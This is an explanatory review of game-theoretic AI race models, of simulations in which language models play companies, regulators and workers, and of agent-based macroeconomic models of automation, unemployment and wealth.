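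If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for the firm that achieves it. Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026, the public policy school where two of the authors work).

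As an invented example, suppose that AGI carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that costs every firm 1,000, and otherwise earns the winner 100. The expected payoff from building it is 80 − 200 = −120, so a firm with no rivals would not try. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the expected payoff is −200 for staying out and −160 for joining the race with an even chance of winning.

The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms for which AGI is worth having spend part of the extra resources on making it safe, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many firms and increase it in one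 with few. Han's model has no such reversal, because its teams have no budget to divide.

The model also suggests that a firm can gain from a believable promise to go slowly, since its rivals then have less reason to hurry. The experiment offers some support for this, because participants were more likely to switch to safe play after a rival had played safe.

Even the effect of adding firms depends on the model. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), models players who all risk destruction if their activity exceeds an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger there too, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. In the later model, competition is dangerous because it takes money away from safety, and more firms make this worse. A government that wanted to encourage mergers to improve safety would first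 need to know which model fits the industry.

### A single prize and unmeasured parameters

The dilemma in Han's short race depends on the slower team receiving none of the prize. If s is 1.5 and the slower team receives 20% of the prize when the race ends, safe play spreads when p is above 0.59, instead of 0.78. With a 40% share, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma disappears. The slower team would get 40% if the two teams divided the prize in proportion to their speeds, as they already divide the market in each round.

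The rules also cancel the prize if the unsafe winner suffers a setback, although the safe team could carry on. If the safe team could still finish and win, safe play would spread above 0.54.

It is uncertain how close the AI race is to winner-take-all. Second place is worth more if followers can copy the leader quickly, and the speed of copying was also central to RAND's model of rival economies. The loser's AI might also be able to cause a catastrophe. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that in that case, at some levels of risk, the only equilibrium is for both sides to pause.

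No one has estimated the parameters for real developers. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the race were hard to obtain. They chose values such as 4 for the market and 10,000 for the prize to separate short races from long ones. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes evolutionary models of this type as highly stylised and calls for calibrating them with experiments and field data.

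Companies know roughly how many weeks safety testing adds to a release, which would give an estimate of s. Estimating p is much harder because the setback that matters most may never have happened.

Imitation is hard to observe in a race for a decisive prize. Players in the model learn from the results of many races, but a race to AGI would happen only once, among a handful of companies. The imitation rule fits smaller contests better, such as successive product releases, where companies can see whether a rival's shortcuts helped. Researchers could also study the pauses of 2026, comparing how long rivals tested their models before and after each one to see whether they slowed down in response or used the time to catch up.

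## Language models as simulated companies, regulators and workers

The players in Han's race follow simple rules, such as starting safe and then copying the rival. Some modellers now replace these rules with a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. In each round, the program gives the language model a written description of the situation, prompts it for a decision, and uses the reply to update the simulation.

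A language model can respond to details that the modeller never wrote a rule for. It can negotiate, refer back to earlier rounds, or play a worried assembly-line worker in her fifties. This answers an old complaint that simulated people are too simple. But Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argue that using language models worsens another problem, that agent-based models have too little connection to evidence. Anyone can read the copying rule and trace its effects, but nobody can say exactly why a language model made a particular choice, which it computes from billions of numbers. The same description may also produce a different choice next time.

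The layout of a prompt can also change a simulation's results, even when the meaning stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They always described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and changed only the layout of that description. This shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by one point in another model.

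Language models are also trained on text about famous games and past events. A simulated society may therefore reproduce a published result because the model has memorized it, rather than through the interaction of its agents.

### Testing whether the player can follow the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, 41 kinds of question in several wordings and collected 685 answers.

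| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score the end of a race | 53% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen could recite the rules but often lost track of the race, which undermines any claim that it cut corners because it was behind. Supplying the correct result of a calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%. Reversing the order of the possible answers changed nothing in seven comparisons. Paraphrasing changed 12 of 41 answers, but only three of these changes affected whether the answer was right.

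Pham and colleagues also tested whether giving a model correct arithmetic changes how it plays. In 30 races, players received a card showing what each choice would earn in the current round, how far it would advance the company and how much risk it would add. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% in 30 races without the card to 60.8% with it, while average earnings hardly changed. The margins of error overlap (48% to 56% without the card, 51% to 68% with it), so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the card may have increased unsafe play by highlighting that it always earns more within a single round, rather than by improving understanding.

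In another test, Pham and colleagues told the same race as eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed how Qwen played when P meant safe, by up to 34 percentage points compared with a version with no story, but none did when Q meant safe. Because the rules were identical and Qwen updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time, the researchers treat these differences as sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategy.

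### Seven models and 340 people

The main comparison uses seven other models. None of them took the audit, so by the study's own standard their choices are not yet evidence of strategic thinking. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. They also fitted a statistical model to find which feature of the race best predicted each player's next choice.

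| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

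GPT-5.4-nano's average came within two points of the human average, but different factors predicted its behaviour. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A modeller who checked only the average would have accepted GPT-5.4-nano as a realistic substitute for people.

The evolutionary model of this game predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. No language model in the study followed that pattern. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe play fell gradually, from 100% to 72% to 54%, and GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level.

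Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was already playing safe at 60% risk, where the theory predicts that nearly everyone will play unsafe. Playing safe at that risk is better for two identical players, though a company can't count on an unknown rival making the same choice. Over an average race of nine rounds at 60% risk, two safe players can expect about 59 each and two unsafe players about 27. At 10%, unsafe play does slightly better, at 61 to 59.

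As with the human experiment, these mismatches don't refute the theory, but they do show that fixing the payoffs doesn't fix the behaviour.

The language models also varied much less than people. A program grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, and people produced all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered nearly all the Claude sequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets 340 individuals against one model run 60 times, but a modeller using a language model to represent a whole population would also run one model many times. The lack of variation could matter, because in the epidemic simulations of Rahmandad and Sterman, differences between individuals changed both the speed and the size of the outbreak.

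Writing a different personality for each agent does not solve this, because a personality in a prompt works as an instruction, and the modeller who writes it largely chooses the result. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested, replacing the most cautious description with the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the original experiment, which used people, willingness to gamble had little effect on how they played.

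In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, although under Han's theory extra teams make the dilemma worse. However, each setting had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the results are a weak test of the theory.

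### Users, developers and regulators

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulated regulation with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old models. The agents are a user who decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer who decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce them. If the user adopts a safe product, each agent gains a payoff of 4. Following the rules reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and punishment for breaking them reduces it by 1.5. Enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in one version and 5 in another.

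If users adopt the product whatever the regulator does, the regulator saves money by not enforcing the rules, unless it earns enough from catching violators. When the regulator doesn't enforce the rules, the developer saves money by ignoring them. Under "conditional trust", users adopt the product only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. A lax regulator then earns nothing, while a strict one facing a compliant developer earns 4 minus an enforcement cost of 0.5, or 3.5. If enforcement costs 5, the strict regulator loses 1.

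In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's agents more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large it had the opposite effect. Users refused to trust, developers broke the rules and regulators did nothing, even when enforcement was cheap. A government deciding whether to publish its regulator's record would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it consulted.

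Repeating the interaction changed the results again. Over ten rounds without conditional trust, the developers and regulators simulated by GPT-4o began cooperatively but became less cooperative, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell at first and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that the agents can't have been repeating a known solution, because their game is too unusual to appear in the models' training data. But they also suggest that GPT-4o's choices reflect what it absorbed about real companies and regulators, including the European Union's AI Act. If so, the simulation partly repeats public commentary on regulation and is weak evidence about what regulators will do.

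The argument about unusual games also weakens over time. Several of the same researchers had already published the game with its theoretical solution, and Han's analysis of the race dates from 2019, so newer models may well have been trained on both. Researchers could test this by changing the payoffs until the published answer is wrong and seeing whether the agents adjust.

### Products that play their own companies

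In a prototype from May 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that made them, in a race towards artificial general intelligence under the governments of the United States and China. Each turn represents a year. A company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. Panels made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini check the moves and score the outcome.

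The builders completed dozens of runs, each covering three simulated years. Claude improved most on its starting score, and runs in which companies exchanged messages ended with higher scores for world prosperity. DeepSeek repeatedly became more transparent and democratic than its assigned values implied. The builders call these findings preliminary. They also found that the scoring formula heavily influenced strategy, with companies buying more computing power when it gave more weight to resources and holding back when it gave more weight to alignment. Three of the four competitors have a related model on the judging panel, so outside judges need to check the scores.

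There is little reason to expect a language model to make the same decisions as the company that built it. Executives, investors and employees shape the company's choices, whereas the company trains the model to help customers. Commercial pressure reportedly shortened Anthropic's wait before using new models to build their successors, but Claude faces none of that pressure in the game unless the modeller includes it.

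It is also unclear which of a company's models should represent it. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano both come from OpenAI, but in the two-player race one made unsafe choices 17% of the time and the other 54%.

The builders could test whether it matters which model plays which company by swapping the roles, so that Claude plays OpenAI and GPT plays Anthropic. If behaviour follows the assigned company, any capable model could play it, but if it follows the language model, the simulation is measuring the models' own tendencies. To check whether either version resembles the real companies, the builders could compare the simulated choices with decisions that the companies made after the models' training ended.

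### Workers who choose whether to retrain

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers whose ages, occupations and wages match official statistics. Once a year, a language model receives a short description of each employed worker, including how strongly AI affects their job, and chooses whether the worker will learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work.

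Written rules determine the outcome of each worker's choice. Successful retraining raises the worker's wage by 21%, and failed retraining lowers it by 5%. Workers in highly exposed jobs who stay in them take a 25% pay cut.

In the simulation using GLM-4-Flash, the best-paid tenth of workers earned 7.7 times as much as the worst-paid tenth after five years, up from 5.3 times, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.325 to 0.388. With three other language models, the pay ratio reached 8.8, 9.5 and 9.8. The ratio rose with all four models, but the largest increase was nearly twice the smallest.

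In the most revealing test, Hu and colleagues replaced the language model with random choices. They ran each version 30 times, with and without AI's effects on jobs. The table shows the average pay ratio after five years.

| Who chooses | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Random choice | 5.7 | 5.8 |

When choices were random, AI made no measurable difference to inequality. Its effect in this simulation therefore depends on how the language model reacts to the descriptions, the part of the simulation that nobody can inspect. If these runs also started near 5.3, more than half of the increase happened without AI.

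Retraining probably explains much of it. Agents tried to retrain 3,289 times in the main run, in roughly 70% of employed workers' decisions, compared with the 25% expected if they chose randomly among the four options. A worker who succeeded every year would end up with 2.6 times the original wage. The model has no firms, so it doesn't require any demand for these newly skilled workers, and a worker can become a manager without a vacancy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast Chinese wages.

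A simulated training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers earning less than 80,000 a year led to 547 more attempts at retraining but only 134 more successes. The pay ratio ended up somewhat lower than without the subsidy, but the Gini coefficient did not clearly improve. In every round, at least 93% of eligible agents took part. That figure reflects how readily a language model accepts an offer of training, so a real programme would need evidence from real workers.

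### Households and the memory of Covid

Other researchers use language models to simulate a whole economy. In *EconAgent* (2023), each agent decides how much to work and spend, while written rules set taxes and interest rates. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building such simulations, reran *EconAgent* with 100 agents over 240 months and found that replacing the language model changed how the simulated economy behaved.

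*EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds firms, a longer memory and an index of economic mood. Over 20 simulated years, unemployment and wage growth moved in opposite directions (correlation −0.52), as they often do in real economies. This pattern was partly programmed, because a formula makes agents spend less and seek more work whenever the mood index falls below zero, although the team says that it emerged from the agents' caution and that nobody programmed it.

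Liu and colleagues tested a sudden shock by adding one sentence to every agent's prompt, announcing the American Covid-19 emergency of March 2020. Simulated unemployment jumped and stayed high through 2021. They see this as evidence that an economic shock can be introduced through a verbal description. But GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the agents, was probably trained on a great deal of text about what happened to jobs in 2020. An invented emergency with no known outcome would be a fairer test.

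### What critics ask for and builders offer

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour that used language models. For validation, fourteen relied mainly on a loose resemblance to familiar social patterns, and twelve on judges, who were sometimes the studies' own authors or another language model. Twelve compared their results with human data, and only one relied mainly on checks of internal consistency, such as varying the inputs. Some used more than one main method. The journal version of the review is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

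Some modellers respond by giving the language model less to do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation that combines written rules with language-model agents and checks whether the agents behave coherently. Hu and colleagues similarly left wages to written rules. Readers can inspect these rules, but the random-choice test by Hu and colleagues showed that the main result can still come from the language model's decisions, which are not open to the same inspection.

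Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025), in *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, share the critics' worries but also see productive ways to combine language models with agent-based simulation. Ye and colleagues argue that how much testing a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Someone looking for ideas should at least check that a result holds when the prompt, random seed and model change. Someone claiming to know why a pattern arises should also vary the agents' memory and how they interact, and policy advice needs the most demanding tests. The findings on the training subsidy have not yet passed such tests, since Hu and colleagues report its effects for only one language model.

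## Automation and unemployment in agent-based macroeconomic models

In the model by Hu and colleagues, simulated Chinese workers could train for better jobs without any firm having to offer those jobs. Agent-based macroeconomic models include firms, banks and a government that all follow written rules, so the number of jobs depends on what firms sell.

One family of these models began with *Schumpeter meeting Keynes* by Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini (2010). Joseph Schumpeter described how innovation drives growth and ruins established businesses, while John Maynard Keynes argued that employment depends on how much people and firms spend. In the combined model, demand and innovation affect each other and together shape long-term growth as well as booms and slumps. Dosi, Pereira and colleagues (2021) extended the model in *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector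 agent-based model* to study when new technology destroys more jobs than it creates.

### One period in the simulated economy

The extended model contains workers, firms that make machines, firms that make consumer goods, banks, a central bank and a government. It is stock-flow consistent, which means every payment is someone's receipt and every financial asset is someone's liability. So if a firm cuts its wage bill, the modellers have to account for where the money goes instead.

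At the start of each period, scientific progress occasionally makes a new generation of machines possible. People become more skilled if they had a job in the last period and less skilled if they didn't. Firms receive the machines they ordered earlier. Machine makers spend a fixed share of past sales on research, partly to invent and partly to copy rivals, and then advertise their machines to old customers and some new ones.

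Consumer-goods firms now plan production. For example, a hypothetical bakery sold 1,000 loaves last period and expects to sell the same again. It wants 100 loaves in stock and has 50, so it plans to bake 1,050. If each worker makes ten loaves, it needs 105 workers. If its machines can't make that many loaves, it orders more machines and pays in advance, from past profits or with a bank loan. Banks limit each firm's credit according to its past sales and rank borrowers by how sound their finances are.

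Job seekers apply to a few firms chosen at random, and large firms receive more applications. Each firm makes a wage offer to the applicants it wants, and workers take the best offer they get. There is no second round of bargaining, so some jobs stay empty while some people stay unemployed.

Firms then pay wages, the government pays unemployment benefits, and people go shopping. They spend income up to the median on basic goods and keep anything above that for luxury goods, which they may have to save for. Firms and industries gain or lose customers according to how their prices, quality and other features compare with the average:

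new market share = old share × [1 + χ × (own competitiveness − average) / average]

If χ is 1, a firm with 20% of the market that is 10% more competitive than average ends up with 22%. Customers switch faster when χ is higher.

At the end of the period, firms pay taxes and repay part of their debts. Those with almost no customers, or with debts larger than their assets, close down, and their banks bear the losses. New firms enter, and more do so when finance is easy to obtain. The computer then adds up the results for the whole economy.

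The demand loop from the Australian model also appears here, but it emerges from the separate decisions of workers and firms, without an equation for total demand.

### Better machines and new products

In simplified form, the number of workers an industry needs is

workers = units sold × production stages per unit / stages one worker completes

If an industry sells 1,000 units a period, each unit takes two stages of work, and each worker completes 20 stages a period, the industry needs 100 workers. If a better machine lets each worker complete 25 stages, it needs only 80. Economists call this process innovation, a cheaper way of making the same thing. The industry keeps all 100 workers only if it sells 25% more, either because it lowers its prices or because its customers earn more.

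Product innovation affects employment through the number of production stages. Each new generation of machines may give rise to a new luxury industry, whose products tend to be more complex than existing ones, as a car is more complex than a loaf of bread. If the new product takes 2.5 stages instead of two, the better machines still leave work for 100 people per 1,000 units. In the model's equations, the number of stages tends to rise with the size of the technical advance, so a big jump in productivity tends, by assumption, to bring a more laborious product.

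Dosi and colleagues first ran the model under a "Fordist" labour market, which they associate with Western economies from the Second World War to the late 1970s. In this system, wages rise in line with average productivity, and firms dismiss workers only when they are losing money. Over 100 runs, unemployment averaged 7.3%, and the economy was at full employment about 41% of the time. They conclude that no episode of deep technological unemployment occurred, but the maximum unemployment rate in their table is 54.9%, so the average describes the usual outcome but not every run and period.

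In *A complexity view on the future of work* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2022), unemployment averages 22% under a "Competitive" labour market, where workers have weaker protection and no automatic share in productivity growth. Income is more concentrated, and only the top fifth of earners can save enough to buy luxury goods. The new industries that would have hired the most people per unit find fewer buyers, and machine makers produce fewer radical innovations. Better machines eliminate more jobs than new products create.

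This result supports the idea that a technology's effect on employment can depend heavily on institutions. It doesn't show which institution matters most, because the two labour markets differ in several rules. The model's design also favours high wages. Households receive wages, bonuses and benefits but no dividends, so profits return to the economy only through channels such as investment, bonuses and taxes. If shareholders spent their profits on luxury goods, a shift of income from workers to shareholders might eliminate fewer jobs.

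Dosi and colleagues warn against applying the Fordist results to other periods. They leave to future work the case where products become simpler, for example through miniaturisation. That case matters greatly for software, because a firm can sell another copy of a program with almost no extra labour.

### Digital technology in Eurace

Eurace is another large agent-based model of a whole economy. *The complexity of the intangible digital economy* (Bertani, Ponta and colleagues, 2021) extends Eurace with intangible digital technology and a digital sector that creates jobs. Digital assets make mass-production firms more productive, so these firms need fewer workers for the same output. The jobs created in the digital sector usually do not make up for the loss, and unemployment rises.

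The simulated digital businesses also show increasing returns, meaning their cost per unit falls as they sell more. A few firms capture most of the market, and customers become locked in to their products. These well-known features of the software industry help explain why a digital sector can grow without hiring many people.

The amount of unemployment depends on how fast firms invest and on what the technology does. Bertani, Raberto and Teglio (2020) found that technological unemployment emerges in the long run when firms invest quickly in digital assets. Bertani's 2021 thesis, *Digital Innovation and its Potential Consequences*, compares two versions of the technology. The first makes all of a firm's inputs more productive. The second makes it easier for the firm to replace one input with another, and distinguishes between activities within a company and between workers with different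 levels of education. An article with the same title (Bertani, Raberto and colleagues, 2021) calls this second version the "elasticity augmenting approach". Both versions produce unemployment when investment is fast, but the second produces less because the forces that create new jobs work better.

Bertani considers the second version more realistic, which is a reason to give its milder result more weight. But the two versions use different equations, and a reader who saw only one would not know how much the result depends on the equation.

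Eurace and the Fordist model differ mainly in how they treat new industries. In the Fordist model, Dosi and colleagues assume that new products need more work per unit, whereas the digital sector in Eurace usually creates too few jobs to replace those its products eliminate. Company accounts could help show which assumption suits AI. Researchers could compare how many people AI companies and their suppliers employ per million dollars of sales with the same figure for the industries that lose customers to them.

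### Workers on a network of occupations

In the Keynes–Schumpeter model, workers differ in skill but not in trade, so a dismissed baker can apply to a car factory. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) instead focuses on which jobs people can move to, and leaves out firms, wages and spending.

The model uses records of how American workers changed occupation between 2010 and 2017. It links 464 occupations in a network, and each link is stronger the more often people moved from one occupation to the other. In each time step, some workers lose their jobs and some vacancies open at random. More workers lose their jobs in occupations that have too many, and more vacancies open in those that have too few. Each unemployed person then sends one application, most often to an occupation with many vacancies that people from the same previous occupation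 have often entered. Each vacancy goes to one of its applicants, chosen at random.

Even when there are enough vacancies, this process leaves people out of work. If s people apply for v vacancies in an occupation, the expected number of hires is

hires = v × (1 − e^(−s/v))

With 120 vacancies and 100 applicants, about 68 people find work, because some vacancies attract several applicants and others none. If workers from three other shrinking occupations also apply, bringing the total to 400 applicants, 116 people find work, and each applicant's chance falls from 68% to 29%. Work in an occupation can therefore become hard to find even if the occupation itself is not at risk of automation. The modellers give the example of childcare, which faces little direct risk but which many people displaced from other work could do.

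Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues based the size of the shock on estimates by Frey and Osborne, who combined expert opinion with a machine-learning program to give each occupation a probability of computerisation. The simulated change takes place over 30 years, with most of it occurring in about ten. The table gives the results from their 2019 preprint, *Automation and occupational mobility*. Long-term unemployment means more than 27 weeks without work.

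| | Observed network | Anyone can move to any occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at the peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at the peak | 2.6% | about 1.0% |

The limits on mobility more than double the rise in unemployment, from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. They also account for almost all of the increase in long-term unemployment.

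Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a 72% probability of computerisation, but during the shock, long-term unemployment rises by 19% among dispatchers and falls by about the same percentage among pharmacy aides. If everyone could move freely between occupations, the two groups would fare alike. A retraining programme that ranked occupations only by exposure to automation would treat both groups the same and so misjudge one of them.

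According to the published article, the network can deepen inequality. In a scenario where low-wage occupations are more likely to be automated, their position in the network also tends to increase long-term unemployment among their workers.

The modest national peak depends on a generous assumption by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that everyone works shorter hours, which keeps the total number of jobs constant. If automation eliminates half of all work, for example, hours halve. An occupation that loses 72% of its work then keeps 56% of its jobs, while one that loses only 10% needs 80% more people. The model shows how hard it is to move workers to where they are needed when there are enough jobs for everyone. It can't show whether there will be enough jobs, and it leaves out household incomes, so it can't capture any drop in spending caused by shorter hours.

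The shock is also modeled roughly. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that an occupation could technically be automated, but the simulation treats a probability of 72% as if 72% of the work disappeared. Their estimates also predate today's language models, so they may rank occupations wrongly for generative AI. The network never changes, although AI could make some moves easier by helping newcomers do skilled work, and others harder by removing the junior posts through which people enter a profession.

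These simplifications make the model easy to check. For large populations, the team replaced the individual workers with equations for the expected numbers in each occupation, and the results closely matched the simulation as long as each occupation had at least 50 workers. The main finding therefore comes from the network and does not depend on simulating individuals. Because the predictions are for named occupations, researchers could also compare them with later unemployment records for each occupation.

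### Forecasts for Austria

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti point out that agent-based models typically reproduce stylised facts but can't forecast the economy. Stylised facts are broad regularities, such as the skewed distribution of firm sizes. Dosi and colleagues list more than thirty that their model reproduces. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) attempted forecasting in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based Model*.

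Poledna and colleagues built a model of Austria with millions of different agents across its sectors, using national accounts, government statistics, census and business data, and tables of what each industry buys from every other. They tested it on out-of-sample forecasts, which predict figures not used to set up the model, and compared it with two standard tools. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the economy's path from households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks.

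Poledna and colleagues describe theirs as the first agent-based model that can compete with benchmark VAR and DSGE models in forecasting. In an earlier working paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) had claimed that it significantly outperformed them in the long run, but the published abstract omits this claim.

Competing with these tools is an achievement for a model with so much detail, because it has many ways to go wrong. The agent-based model also gives policymakers a breakdown of the forecast by industry, based on who buys what from whom, which a VAR doesn't. But a VAR contains only statistical relations between past figures, with no firms or workers. If it forecasts about as well as the agent-based model, good forecasts alone can't show that the agents' rules are right.

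Short-term forecasts also rely on things that change slowly. Next year, most Austrian firms will use roughly the same machines, buy from the same suppliers and employ the same number of people per unit of output. Rapid automation would change these quantities. A modeller could enter a 30% cut in the labour that accountancy firms need and trace the first effects on their suppliers and their employees' spending. But data from ordinary years would not show how fast the firms adopt AI, whether they lower their fees, or what new services people buy with the savings.

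A closer test would use an earlier technology that spread quickly through one industry. Researchers could set up the model with data from before the change, give it only the productivity of the new machines, and compare the simulated path of employment with the actual one. In the Keynes–Schumpeter family, a machine maker's chance of innovating depends on how many workers it assigns to research. If generative AI, unlike the earlier technology, can do part of that research, the model also needs a self-improvement loop like the one Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

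### Too many parameters

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a recent model in the same tradition, describes the standard criticism of agent-based macroeconomic models, which is that they have too many parameters and their builders validate them only against stylised facts. This creates a serious risk of equifinality, where different parameter settings reproduce the same facts, so a model that fits those facts could still predict almost any effect of automation.

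One reply is to set the parameters from data. Poledna (2018), presenting an early version of the Austrian model at the *TI Complexity in Economics Seminars*, explained that the team had set every parameter from the data of a single benchmark year. This leaves little room to adjust the model until its output looks right. However, the data do not determine the form of the model's rules, such as how firms arrive at their expectations, which no statistical office records.

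In a 2022 paper, Dosi and colleagues instead varied 93 parameters and starting values to see which ones matter. They first changed one at a time along ten paths and found that 64 had a statistically significant effect on at least one of the results. Running the full model for every combination would have taken too long, so they fitted a faster statistical approximation to a sample of runs and used it to measure each parameter's influence.

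The parameter that most affected unemployment was χ within industries, the speed at which customers switch to more competitive firms. Next came the productivity of capital in the machine-making sector and the number of job applications unemployed people send. Unemployment was highest when customers switched quickly and job seekers sent few applications. Dosi and colleagues conclude that unemployment in their model depends more on competition between firms than on technology.

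The approximation is too imprecise to firmly support that conclusion. At the model's standard settings, the approximation's 95% interval for unemployment runs from −13% to 40%, which contains the averages for both labour markets, and its map of the results includes unemployment rates of up to 110%. The direct comparison of the two labour markets is stronger evidence because it uses 100 runs of the full model for each. It would be stronger still if Dosi and colleagues repeated it across the range of plausible parameters and with new products that need less labour than old ones.

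## Who owns the automated capital: an agent-based model of wealth and taxation

The Keynes–Schumpeter model pays households no dividends, so it can't show who gains when income moves from workers to the owners of machines. Leonard Wossnig of University College London studies that question in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a working paper from June 2026. Wossnig, the only author, used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to help write and debug the code, produce figures and draft the text.

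The model has 2,000 households, one firm that represents all business, a government and the rest of the world. Only the households are separate agents. Each simulation runs for 600 periods, and most of the parameters are yearly rates, so a period is roughly a year.

### Following one payment

Every period, the program checks that the bank deposits of the four sectors add up to zero, with debts counted as negative deposits. It also checks that the sectors' net worth adds up to the capital stock, which is the value of all machines and computers. The tables behind these checks use a layout found in earlier stock-flow consistent models, such as the benchmark model in *Agent based-stock flow consistent macroeconomics* (Caiani, Godin and colleagues, 2016).

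Suppose a worker produces goods worth £100 and earns £100. Households in the model spend 85% of what they earn from work. If we ignore taxes, the worker buys new shares with the other £15, and the firm turns its unsold output into machines.

| Step | Household deposits | Firm deposits | Household shares | Capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays wages | +100 | −100 | | |
| Household buys goods | −85 | +85 | | |
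| Household buys new shares | −15 | +15 | +15 | |
| Firm builds machines | | | | +15 |
| Total change | 0 | 0 | +15 | +15 |

The firm gains £15 of machines but owes that value to its shareholders, so its own net worth stays at zero. Total net worth and the capital stock both rise by £15.

These checks catch money that appears from nowhere or vanishes, but they don't test whether people would really save 15% of their wages. The paper's table of payments also contains a slip. Its investment row doesn't add up to zero because it leaves out what the firm earns by producing the machines.

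### The automation index

Leaving out separate productivity terms for labour and capital, output in the basic version is

output = A × [(1 − I)^(1/e) × L^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) × K^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

L is labour, K is capital and A is a constant. The automation index, I, is the share of tasks that capital performs. It rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 on a schedule Wossnig sets in advance. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. At 0.6, neither can easily replace the other.

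Each unit of labour or capital earns what one more unit would add to output, so capital's share of income is the second term in the square brackets divided by the sum of both terms. At the starting value of five units of capital per worker, this share is 25.5%. If the value of I jumped to 0.95 while the capital stock stayed the same, the share would be 98%. If capital then grew a hundredfold, its share would fall to 68%, because the few remaining human tasks would limit output.

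### Lasting differences in returns

Wealth becomes unequal because some households earn more on their investments than others, year after year. Each household has an advantage or disadvantage relative to the average return, which changes as follows:

next year's advantage = 0.92 × this year's advantage + a random change

The standard deviation across households is 0.05, or five percentage points. A household that earns five points more than average this year can expect to earn 4.6 points more next year, and 5 / (1 − 0.92) = 62.5 points more in total as the advantage fades. It would end up with nearly twice the wealth of an average household that started with the same amount.

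Wealth doesn't all end up with one household because wage earners keep buying shares and newcomers with little wealth replace 2% of households each period. Without a government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own about 24% of all wealth.

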